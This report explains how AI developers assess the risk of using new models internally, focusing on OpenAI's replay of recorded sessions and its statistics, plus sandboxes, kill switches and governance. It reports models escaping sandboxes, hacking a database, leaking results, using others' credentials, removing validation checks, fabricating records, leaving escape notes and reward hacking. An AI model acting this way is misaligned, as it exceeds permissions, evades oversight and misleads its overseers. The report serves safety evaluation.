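# Assessing the risk of using a new AI model inside its developer by replaying past conversations

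## What internal deployment is and why it needs its own risk assessment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by its developer's own staff or automated processes, whether or not the public has access. When a company finishes training a large model, its staff usually get to use it weeks or months before the public does. They use it to write software, analyse data and run experiments. Automated processes, which run without a person operating them, use the model to change code, launch training runs, produce training data or check the output of other models.

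Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, internally on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and behaviour. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, count at least six weeks from then to the announcement on 7 April, when Anthropic released the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. They give a gap of roughly six months for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and see a trend towards shorter gaps, but their evidence for the trend is weak. The three weeks they cite for GPT-5 is the time outside testers had with the model before release, and OpenAI may have used it internally for longer.

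At the start of such a period, the developer has to decide on the rollout with almost no record of how the model behaves in real work. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a partial solution called Deployment Simulation, which takes recorded sessions with an earlier model, has the new model produce the next response, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Most of the testing used conversations between ChatGPT and the public, but OpenAI also presented the procedure as a way to assess risk before internal deployments.

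Definitions of internal deployment differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, restricts the term to systems available only to the company that built them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues object that this leaves out a model that is on public sale and also does sensitive work inside the company. They instead define internal deployment by the work the model does, which they call "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Their objection is a good one, because a model keeps its permissions inside the company after a public launch, and the risk comes largely from those permissions.

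### Agents, trajectories and misbehaviour

A chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. Software around the model gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. When the model requests a tool (a tool call), the software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. A trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results for one task. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's researchers set out their procedure, reports that a typical trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on or change things outside the conversation.

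Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can reveal what step a model took and why. A large company generates too much of this text for people to read it all, so developers use graders, which are language models instructed to label whether a response shows a given kind of misbehaviour.

Some of that misbehaviour is misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. Delaney and colleagues distinguish this from lack of skill. Faulty code that a model writes because the task was too hard for it does not count as misalignment.

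Reward hacking is a common form of misalignment. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, and a model can learn to score well without doing the task. Delaney and colleagues mention writing code that passes its tests but does not work, and tampering with the test software. Williams and colleagues found a form in GPT-5.1 that they call "calculator hacking," in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. The arithmetic is harmless, but the behavior would mislead a user about where the answer came from. A model can do this without a hostile aim, and the same is true of much of the behavior described below.

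### What sets internal use apart

Apollo Research named three features of internal deployment in 2025: weaker safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

A model used inside the company may have weaker safeguards than the public version, with wider permissions to modify code, execute commands and access company resources. Apollo Research rightly says only that the safeguards are "possibly weaker", since little is public about how companies configure their internal tools. Developers do keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards, and Anthropic confirms that it used such a version of Mythos Preview in some evaluations. But this doesn't establish that engineers use these versions for their everyday work.

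Apollo uses "privileged access" to describe who can use the system. This may be the whole company, a few teams, or only executives, and it may include other AI systems, which then use the model with no person in between. Delaney and colleagues use the same phrase to describe what the model itself can access: training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, proprietary code, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which someone would need in order to copy it).

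Privileged application is the use of the model for work that the public never gives it, especially AI research. This is already routine. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies, and neither measures how closely people check the code. Even so, they make it hard to treat internal use as a small trial before the real deployment.

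### The routes to harm

Internal deployment can cause harm most directly when a model acts against its instructions. Transformer describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models without their usual guardrails, including an unreleased model, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database that included the answers to the test. The database belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. In the other, an unreleased model posted benchmark results publicly despite instructions to keep them private. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen when an engineer asks for help with a bug. But it shows that an unreleased model can damage a company that has never dealt with it, which used to be a matter of argument.

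METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

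An insider can also misuse a model that does exactly as it is told. An employee might use it for a cyberattack, or to help a foreign government obtain the weights. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models make the problem of disloyal employees worse, because the models are both powerful tools for them and valuable things to steal. Apollo Research considers a small group inside a company seizing political power by using capabilities that nobody outside knows about. This is a hypothetical future scenario that assumes systems far ahead of public ones.

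Threats from outsiders are harder to classify. A hacker or a state could steal the weights, or gain access to the model while it runs. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this risk begins when the weights exist, so switching off internal use does not remove it. Delaney and colleagues largely set outsiders aside because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. They may be right, but they also say that a widening gap between internal and public capabilities would make internal models more attractive targets. Preventing theft is mainly a matter for the company's security, however the model itself behaves.

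The remaining route is for the model to corrupt research on its successors. An agent that helps build the next model could poison its training data, alter the code that trains it, or distort the tests meant to find its faults. The corruption could be subtle. Transformer gives the examples of fudged numbers, buried results and researchers steered towards dead ends, which it says are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance in research. Such errors could also carry over from one generation of models to the next. There is little public evidence that a model has corrupted research in this way. The closest is a Reuters report, relayed by Transformer, that a model used internally at OpenAI left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

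Counting misbehaviour in ordinary work helps a developer assess the risk of unauthorised actions, and of corrupted research if graders can recognise it. It helps little in assessing the risk from thieves and malicious employees, who might find a perfectly obedient model more useful than one that misbehaves.

### Why tests for public release do not settle the question

Testing a product before it goes on sale makes sense when the buyer bears the risk. METR gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, but argues that AI models are different because merely possessing or using one inside the company can endanger people outside it. A test scheduled for the public launch may come after months of internal use, too late to prevent any harm done in that time. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, in addition to the later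 tests.

Running the same tests earlier would still leave a gap, because the conditions differ:

- **Users.** The public includes people who try to extract forbidden content. Staff mostly set long technical tasks, and some of the users are other programs.
- **Permissions.** A public chatbot has no credentials for the developer's training cluster. An internal agent may.
- **Tools.** Internal agents work with the company's own repositories and services, which a standard test does not contain.
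- **Task length.** A test question may take one response, while an internal task can run for hours.

A model is more likely to do something harmful in a longer task. If it does something harmful in one step out of 10,000, and the steps are independent, the risk is 0.01% in a one-step task and 1 − (0.9999)³⁰⁰, or about 3%, in a 300-step task. Real steps are not independent, since one failed tool call can set off a string of bad decisions, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-running model after incidents of this kind, and concluded that a test is most useful when it reflects both the mix and the length of the trajectories in real use.

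Conventional tests have weaknesses even for public release. Williams and colleagues list the main ones: a test suite may cover too few of the ways people use a model, its prompts are often chosen because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Hard prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can ever be made to do something, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so in ordinary use.

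Some test results also apply to internal use. If a model can find unknown flaws in an operating system during a test, it can do so when used inside the developer, and the developer should plan for that. But the developer can't infer from those results how often the model will behave badly under the permissions and workload of internal use.

### How often, how much and how bad

An assessor has to keep three quantities apart: how often the model misbehaves, how much the company uses it, and how bad the result is, given the model's access and the safeguards around it. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the expected harm over some period is roughly

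expected harm = N × (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …)

where N is the number of responses the model produces in that period, each r is the share of responses that show one kind of misbehaviour, and each s is the average damage from one such response after safeguards have done their work.

In a hypothetical example, a model tries to get around an access restriction in one out of every 100,000 responses. If staff draw 10,000 responses a day from it, they can expect one attempt every ten days. If automated processes raise the total to a million responses a day, they can expect ten attempts a day, even though the model is no more likely to make an attempt in any given response. A monitoring system that stops 99% of attempts would reduce the successful ones to one every ten days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the restriction protects, which could be a colleague's draft or the weights of the company's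 best model.

Deployment Simulation estimates the rates, r. The other quantities have to come from the company's plans and records, and Charnock and colleagues list much of what an outsider would want to see. To gauge use, they ask which tasks the model performs and what share of the company's computing power for running models internally it uses. To gauge severity, they ask how long the model works without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get the model to evade its monitors.

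The formula has limits. An average can hide a failure so rare and so harmful that it should be assessed separately, and nobody has a convincing way to quantify the damage from a subtly corrupted research programme. The quantities also affect one another. An agent with no network access cannot misuse the network, so its measured rate of network misuse will be zero until somebody connects it. A measured rate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the model's tools during measurement match the tools it will have when deployed.

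## What developers check before their staff get a model

A check before internal use protects people only if it can delay the rollout or change its terms. That depends on whether a model has to pass the check before staff get access, what evidence reviewers need, who can refuse, and whether automated processes also need permission. On these points, some developers' documents describe a procedure, some report a particular model's test results, and some state only what the company plans to do. A written procedure is weaker evidence than a test result because a company can write one and then skip it under pressure.

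### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's life from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides this period into three stages and relies on different protections in each. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it can move to the next stage.

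| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI uses four layers of protection. Alignment aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach, usually by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Blocking safeguards, which include the classifiers in the table, stop dangerous requests from users and dangerous actions by the model. Monitoring is meant to detect abnormal behaviour so that staff can investigate and step in. If one layer fails, another should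 prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone in time.

Layered safeguards work best when they fail independently, and they may not. A model that is good at finding holes in a sandbox may also be good at hiding its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI tries to address this by testing how easy a model is to monitor, during training and before release. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

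During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. It uses three barriers to contain a model: a sandbox with restricted permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers by having groups of its strongest models try to break through.

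The company gives three reasons for being so strict at this stage. The models have not yet had all the safety training and review that a public release requires. Researchers sometimes run them at a much larger scale than the public would, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually.

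Employees can already use a model during the research stage, but only inside the isolated environment. OpenAI uses "internal deployment" to mean the later stage, when the model leaves isolation and staff can use it for ordinary work, for example through an employees' version of ChatGPT. Charnock and colleagues proposed a broader definition, which would also cover those 10,000 agents if they were doing AI research. OpenAI does have a check before what it calls internal deployment, but much of what others would call internal use happens before that check.

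### What a model has to pass to leave isolation

A model that leaves isolation can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, since the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before the change, the company isolates the model in case it misbehaves. Afterwards, safety depends much more on the model behaving well and on monitors noticing if it doesn't, so the alignment tests run before the change need to provide strong evidence about how the model will behave.

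According to 日本時事新聞, before OpenAI rolls out a model internally, it requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round safety or security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how the new model tends to behave. The inclusion of replay in OpenAI's stated procedure doesn't show how well it predicts what happens after the rollout.

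OpenAI returned to the subject in December 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats replay as one of several sources of evidence and does not describe it as a gate. The company uses fixed tests, observes models in training and real work, and gives AI agents the job of provoking misbehaviour. Its system cards for GPT-6.2 describe fixed tests for five kinds of failure:

- getting around restrictions, including by attacking infrastructure outside the task
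- misleading users about obstacles that prevented the model from finishing
- destructive actions, exposure of sensitive data, and exceeding permissions
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaking the rules of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

Most of these would matter at least as much to an engineer inside the company as to a customer. But OpenAI already knew to look for all five. To look for others, it uses the agents that provoke misbehaviour, which it calls auditors. An auditor changes a task or its environment, watches what the model does, and uses the result to plan its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in the way, and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. In one kind of case, a model fabricated replacement records without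 telling the user.

Those reported findings help developers decide what to guard against, but like the hard prompts in conventional tests, they don't give a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work. Replaying ordinary sessions can estimate that rate but will probably miss a failure that appears only in unusual circumstances. It makes sense to want both kinds of evidence before a model gets access to the source code. OpenAI says it hopes to make auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

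Neither account of OpenAI's process gives a threshold for passing. If replays showed a new model trying to get around restrictions twice as often as its predecessor, but fixed tests showed it to be more honest about unfinished work, reviewers could hold the model back, let it through with tighter permissions, or decide the attempts were too minor to matter. Judgement may work better than a single threshold, which would have to treat a harmless shortcut and an attempt to steal credentials alike. But without a threshold or a published record of decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding or every model passes.

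The terms of the rollout also provide some protection. OpenAI runs its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same configuration for staff as for the public. If it does so consistently, this partly addresses Apollo Research's concern that internal models may have weaker safeguards, at least for models past the research stage. Employees who use Codex must generally use the Auto-Review feature, which assesses potentially dangerous operations and refers them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models at this stage, especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised destinations.

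Before releasing the model to the public, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools to check its robustness, and publishes the results in a system card. For its most capable models, it also uses outside testers and reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use. Using employees' experience as evidence for public release is reasonable, but it means that staff use the model before some of the most searching tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments that four outside organisations began inside the company in November 2026, which may bring independent scrutiny earlier.

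### Who can refuse

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The Critical rule is therefore more clearly relevant to internal use.

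Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The group can therefore recommend that the company hold a model back, but it cannot overrule the leadership.

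The November process keeps the same bodies, with the board committee supervising. The advisory group "may" examine decisions at each stage, wording that leaves room for a model to move from research to internal use without its review. The group has firmer authority over whether to publish safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

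In the summer of 2026, an independent panel recommended that OpenAI fix this weakness by removing its leadership's power to override the advisory group. The panel's seven researchers and governance experts judged nine AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The people who most want a model in use should not be the only ones who can block it, even though executives do have to weigh safety against the company's other goals and answer for the result.

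OpenAI paused the internal deployment of its long-running model and later restored only limited access, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This is evidence that the company is willing to stop a model once something has gone wrong. Refusing to deploy a model before anything has gone wrong is harder, because the people arguing for refusal have only test results to support them.

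### Automated work and safety cases

Rules about employees' access do little to control a training run that generates millions of model responses with no employee present. OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for such runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used them for years.

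In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of a developer's most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company was still writing a framework, and it doubted that a safety case for AI could soon be as rigorous as one for an aircraft, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents.

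By November OpenAI was describing something firmer. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. The requirement came with a new system, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes as tracking all the work that models do on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. It works as follows:

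1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identification number.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the number to Control Room, which refuses all further requests.

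OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change their own job code, and a safety feature that relied on each of them to include it would eventually be left out of a job. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects every request. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero.

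This is a real check on automated work, and in one respect it is stronger than a review meeting because the software can enforce it on every request. But the software can only confirm that a job has permission, not whether the safety case behind that permission is any good. Raj does not say who approves the cases or what they must contain. OpenAI may have finished its framework in the six weeks after September, or the documents researchers now attach to their jobs may be much less thorough than the term "safety case" suggests.

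An incident on 20 September suggests what a faster stop can achieve. An agent in training that was working on a search task exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but stopping the job still took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and added blocks at two independent layers. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

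Control Room's 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring system decides to stop a job. If people spent most of those two and a half hours working out what was happening, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has since said that it automatically stops a research job when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That would help more, but the first message would already have gone out. The Future of Life Institute's panel raises the same objection, that "detection is not prevention", to the industry's reliance on monitoring.

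The rules are harder to apply when an automated process works outside the research systems, for example an agent that reviews changes to a product's code overnight. OpenAI's monitoring at the internal stage should cover such an agent. But Auto-Review refers doubtful operations back to a user, and overnight there may not be one. A company that wants its internal-use checks to cover automated processes has to decide what happens in that case. The simplest option is to refuse the operation until somebody comes in.

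### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The *AI Safety Index* allows a rougher comparison with other developers. It draws on public documents up to 3 June 2026 and on a survey that included three questions about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the survey. Their answers are self-reported, so they cannot by themselves establish that a company follows the practices it describes. The panel considered such answers together with model cards, research papers and benchmark results.

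The panel recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". OpenAI published its three stages several months later, and as written they do roughly what the panel asked. The panel's main recommendations to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not include this one. That could mean the panel was satisfied with those companies on this point, or only that it thought other problems were more pressing.

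The index's strongest evidence about Anthropic concerns testing. The panel praised Anthropic's evaluations of whether models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It noted that Anthropic makes a serious effort to draw out a model's full abilities in these tests. Both subjects matter a great deal for internal use, but the panel's praise doesn't show when the tests were run. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it, so a test completed by the announcement could have taken place before staff had the model or well after. Anthropic could have used the results to decide whether to give staff the model only if the test came first.

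The panel also wanted Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A qualitative threshold might be that a model must not be able to do the work of a skilled researcher, which leaves room for argument about any model that comes close. A number would leave less room, though nobody has a very good idea what the right number would be for misalignment. A developer could at least commit to one in advance, such as a maximum rate of attempts to bypass restrictions, and publicly explain any exceptions.

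Google DeepMind's written policy goes further than the panel's overall grade of C might suggest. The company updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, to cover misalignment and internal deployment. This shows that it has a stated policy on internal use, but not that a particular model had to pass a particular test before Google's engineers could use it. The panel could not tell which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and it recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google DeepMind looks less clear than OpenAI about who can refuse a deployment, because OpenAI has at least identified who advises and who decides.

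Meta's framework contains provisions on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The panel found that the latest version includes more than before on how Meta identifies risks and models threats, and recommended that Meta set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework. The loss-of-control provisions are relevant to agents with access to internal systems, but they work as a check before staff use only if someone is required to apply them at that point. The panel judged such efforts across the industry as a whole, including Meta's provisions and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, "entirely inadequate" for the most extreme risks.

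All four companies have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Those pledges were about development in general, so a company could abandon them and still keep an unsafe model away from its engineers. But the same competitive pressure applies to both decisions. Internal access to a better model speeds up work on the next one, so delaying that access sets a company back more than delaying a minor product launch.

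Automated use is the hardest point to compare. The panel's summary does not distinguish use by employees from use by automated processes for any of the companies, although METR's warning about rogue deployments covered agents inside all four. OpenAI's rule linking agents' research jobs to safety cases does address automated use directly. Whether a policy that mentions only "internal deployment" applies to a model that grades another model's answers during training depends on how the company interprets the phrase.

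OpenAI's procedure for internal rollouts includes replaying past sessions, while the *AI Safety Index* mentions no such replay in its summary of progress at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. This is weak evidence that those three don't do it, because the index stopped collecting evidence in the month that OpenAI published its method, and a developer could easily run replays for its own use without telling anyone. Any company that keeps records of its engineers' sessions with an earlier model already has sessions it could replay.

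## How a replay is carried out and how rare a failure it can find

To forecast how a candidate model will misbehave, OpenAI samples points in recent recorded sessions, has the model respond at each one, searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and calculates how often each kind occurs. After the rollout, it repeats the measurement on real use.

The idea goes back to a December 2025 post on "production evaluations" by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, who later worked on the June 2026 paper. The paper uses the post's misalignment categories with slight changes. In March 2026 the team publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-5.5, regenerating the last response in recent GPT-5.4 conversations. It cautioned that such results reflect one moment, because the traffic and OpenAI's processing of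 it change over time.

### From a recorded session to a rate

Suppose that, in an ordinary session, an engineer asks a coding agent running on the developer's current model why last night's evaluation job failed. The agent reads the logs and reports that an access token, a kind of password for software, has expired. The engineer writes back, "Please get it running before tonight." The agent explains that it can't renew the token and asks the engineer to do it.

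The developer first samples users' messages from recent traffic, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection. A session with thirty user messages therefore has thirty times the weight of a session with one, and the result is a rate per response. If the sample includes the engineer's second message, the developer keeps the prefix through that message: the question about the failed job, the agent's work on it, and the request to get it running. The developer deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.

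A uniform sample represents only the traffic that was eligible for sampling. For the ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, employees' conversations and any conversation with a file attached. Their internal test used about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, sampled uniformly from the sessions where OpenAI had the full state of the code. If a model misbehaves mostly in sessions that the developer excluded, the replay will underestimate the problem however large the sample is.

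Next, the candidate model responds to each prefix. In a chat, a response is one message. For a coding agent, it is everything the agent does before returning to the user, which may include many tool calls. A second language model, called a tool simulator, invents or reconstructs the results of those calls so that the candidate doesn't act on live systems. In the example, the candidate searches a shared folder, finds a colleague's token, uses it, and tells the engineer that the job is running.

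Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a replay in which model X answers prefixes from model Y. For example, 5.5 → 5.4 means that GPT-5.5 continues GPT-5.4's conversations. For a kind of misbehaviour c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of replayed responses that show it. The developer uses this share to forecast r_c(X), the realised rate once X is in use. Replaying a model on its own prefixes, as in 5.4 → 5.4, checks the replay environment. The model and the mix of conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and realised rates must come from the environment or from chance.

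The developer then runs an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour it does not yet track. In this example, the audit flags the borrowed token. If no existing category covers it, the developer adds one, writes instructions for a grader and freezes them. Freezing the instructions stops the developer from redefining misbehaviour after seeing how the model behaves in use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories and used GPT-5 as the grader, which labelled only the final response in each conversation. Suppose the grader finds a borrowed credential in six of 120,000 responses, or 5 per 100,000.

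After the rollout, the developer runs the same graders on real sessions with the new model. If they find 22 cases in 200,000 responses, the realised rate is 11 per 100,000, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about two. The developer also checks whether the forecast got the direction of change right, and whether real use contained an important kind of misbehaviour missing from its list. Chance could account for much of the error, because the six cases in 120,000 behind the forecast are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per 100,000.

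### What a single response leaves out

The replay stops when the candidate finishes its response, so it doesn't show what the candidate would say if the engineer asked how it had renewed the token, or what it would do when the colleague cancelled the token the next morning. It also misses how users change their behaviour in response to a model. An engineer who has had several good answers may stop checking the agent's work and give it wider permissions.

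Replays are also limited because the old model, not the candidate, took the earlier actions in the prefix. The candidate might have found the colleague's token while answering the engineer's first question, and might already have been running other jobs with it by the time the second message arrived. No recorded prefix contains that situation because the old model never created it. Sampling messages from late in long sessions helps only a little, since the old model made all the earlier decisions in those sessions too. Replays probably miss the most when the candidate works much longer or more persistently than the old model. After its incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must check "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward" as well as whether each action is allowed.

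OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, though they report no figures. This may be because most of the misbehaviour their graders track shows up within a single response, in which case further turns would mainly add cost and the errors of a simulated user. Other errors in the replay may also have hidden an improvement. Either way, the accuracy of average rates for known categories is a poor test of whether simulating more turns helps find slow failures, such as an agent that gradually widens its own permissions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists multi-turn simulation as a possibly important way to make replays more realistic, so OpenAI seems to regard the question as open.

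### How many responses it takes to see a failure

If a failure occurs in a share θ of responses, and the developer samples N independent responses, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − θ)^N

Williams and colleagues say, as an example, that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance, calculated with the formula, is about 9.5%. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

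An assessor usually has a replay with no failures and needs to estimate how common failures could still be. The usual upper limit is the failure rate θ at which a sample of N responses would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Setting (1 − θ)^N equal to 0.05 gives θ ≈ 3/N. For the 120,000 internal sessions, this is about 25 failures per million, if each session counts as one response. OpenAI does not report this limit, which is calculated here from the sample size. If automated processes requested a million responses a day from the model, a replay of this size with no failures would still be compatible with about 25 failures a day.

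For its forecasts, OpenAI uses a smoothed estimate instead of the raw share:

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

Here K is the number of responses that show the misbehaviour. The formula adds half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence to the data. Without it, a category with no occurrences would get a forecast of zero. The ratio between forecast and realised rate would then be undefined or infinite, and a single real case would give the forecast an infinite error under the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues chose. With six cases in 120,000, smoothing only moves the estimate from 5.0 to 5.4 per 100,000. With no cases, it gives 0.4 per 100,000, a sixth of the 95% limit, so a safety reviewer should not read that estimate as the highest rate consistent with the data.

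Measuring how often a failure occurs takes many more responses than noticing it once. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, a developer needs roughly 100 occurrences, which means ten million responses for a failure that occurs once in 100,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that, for a given relative precision, the number of labelled samples needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A small sample gives only an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure, which can't show whether further training made the failure rarer.

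The same difficulty arises when a developer compares a candidate with its predecessor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be convincing evidence of improvement if the count fell from 200 to 100, but a fall from four to two could easily be luck.

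### Finding a kind of failure that nobody expected

The limits above assume a grader knows what to look for. An audit for new kinds of misbehaviour needs more examples, because one odd response among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook or dismiss. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would certainly find any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed there were at most ten new kinds, and allowed a 5% risk of missing any of them. Dividing that risk equally leaves 0.5% for each kind.

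They then looked for the lowest rate at which a failure would have no more than a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an expected count of about 20, because with an expected count of ten, the actual count would fall below ten almost half the time. The threshold for a sample of N conversations is therefore about 20/N. The researchers audited roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, so the threshold was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The same rule gives much higher thresholds for the internal samples. In the table, only the 1 in 35,000 figure is OpenAI's, and the others are calculated from the published sample sizes.

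| Sample | Size | Highest rate compatible with no occurrences (95%) | Threshold for finding a new kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Internal Codex sessions, GPT-5.5 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 | 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 35,000 |

Under the ten-occurrence rule, a new kind of misbehaviour could therefore occur more than 160 times in a million internal responses before an audit of a sample of 120,000 was guaranteed to find it. An audit might well notice a striking failure after one or two examples, though it might also miss a subtle one after fifty. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that an audit finds everything with ten examples, and the paper's only positive evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

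OpenAI gives a lower floor for its experiments, saying that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers sampled about 200,000 messages from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. A failure at that rate has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 responses, but only a 45% chance in the internal test's 120,000, so the floor is too low for that test.

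### Related sessions and mistaken graders

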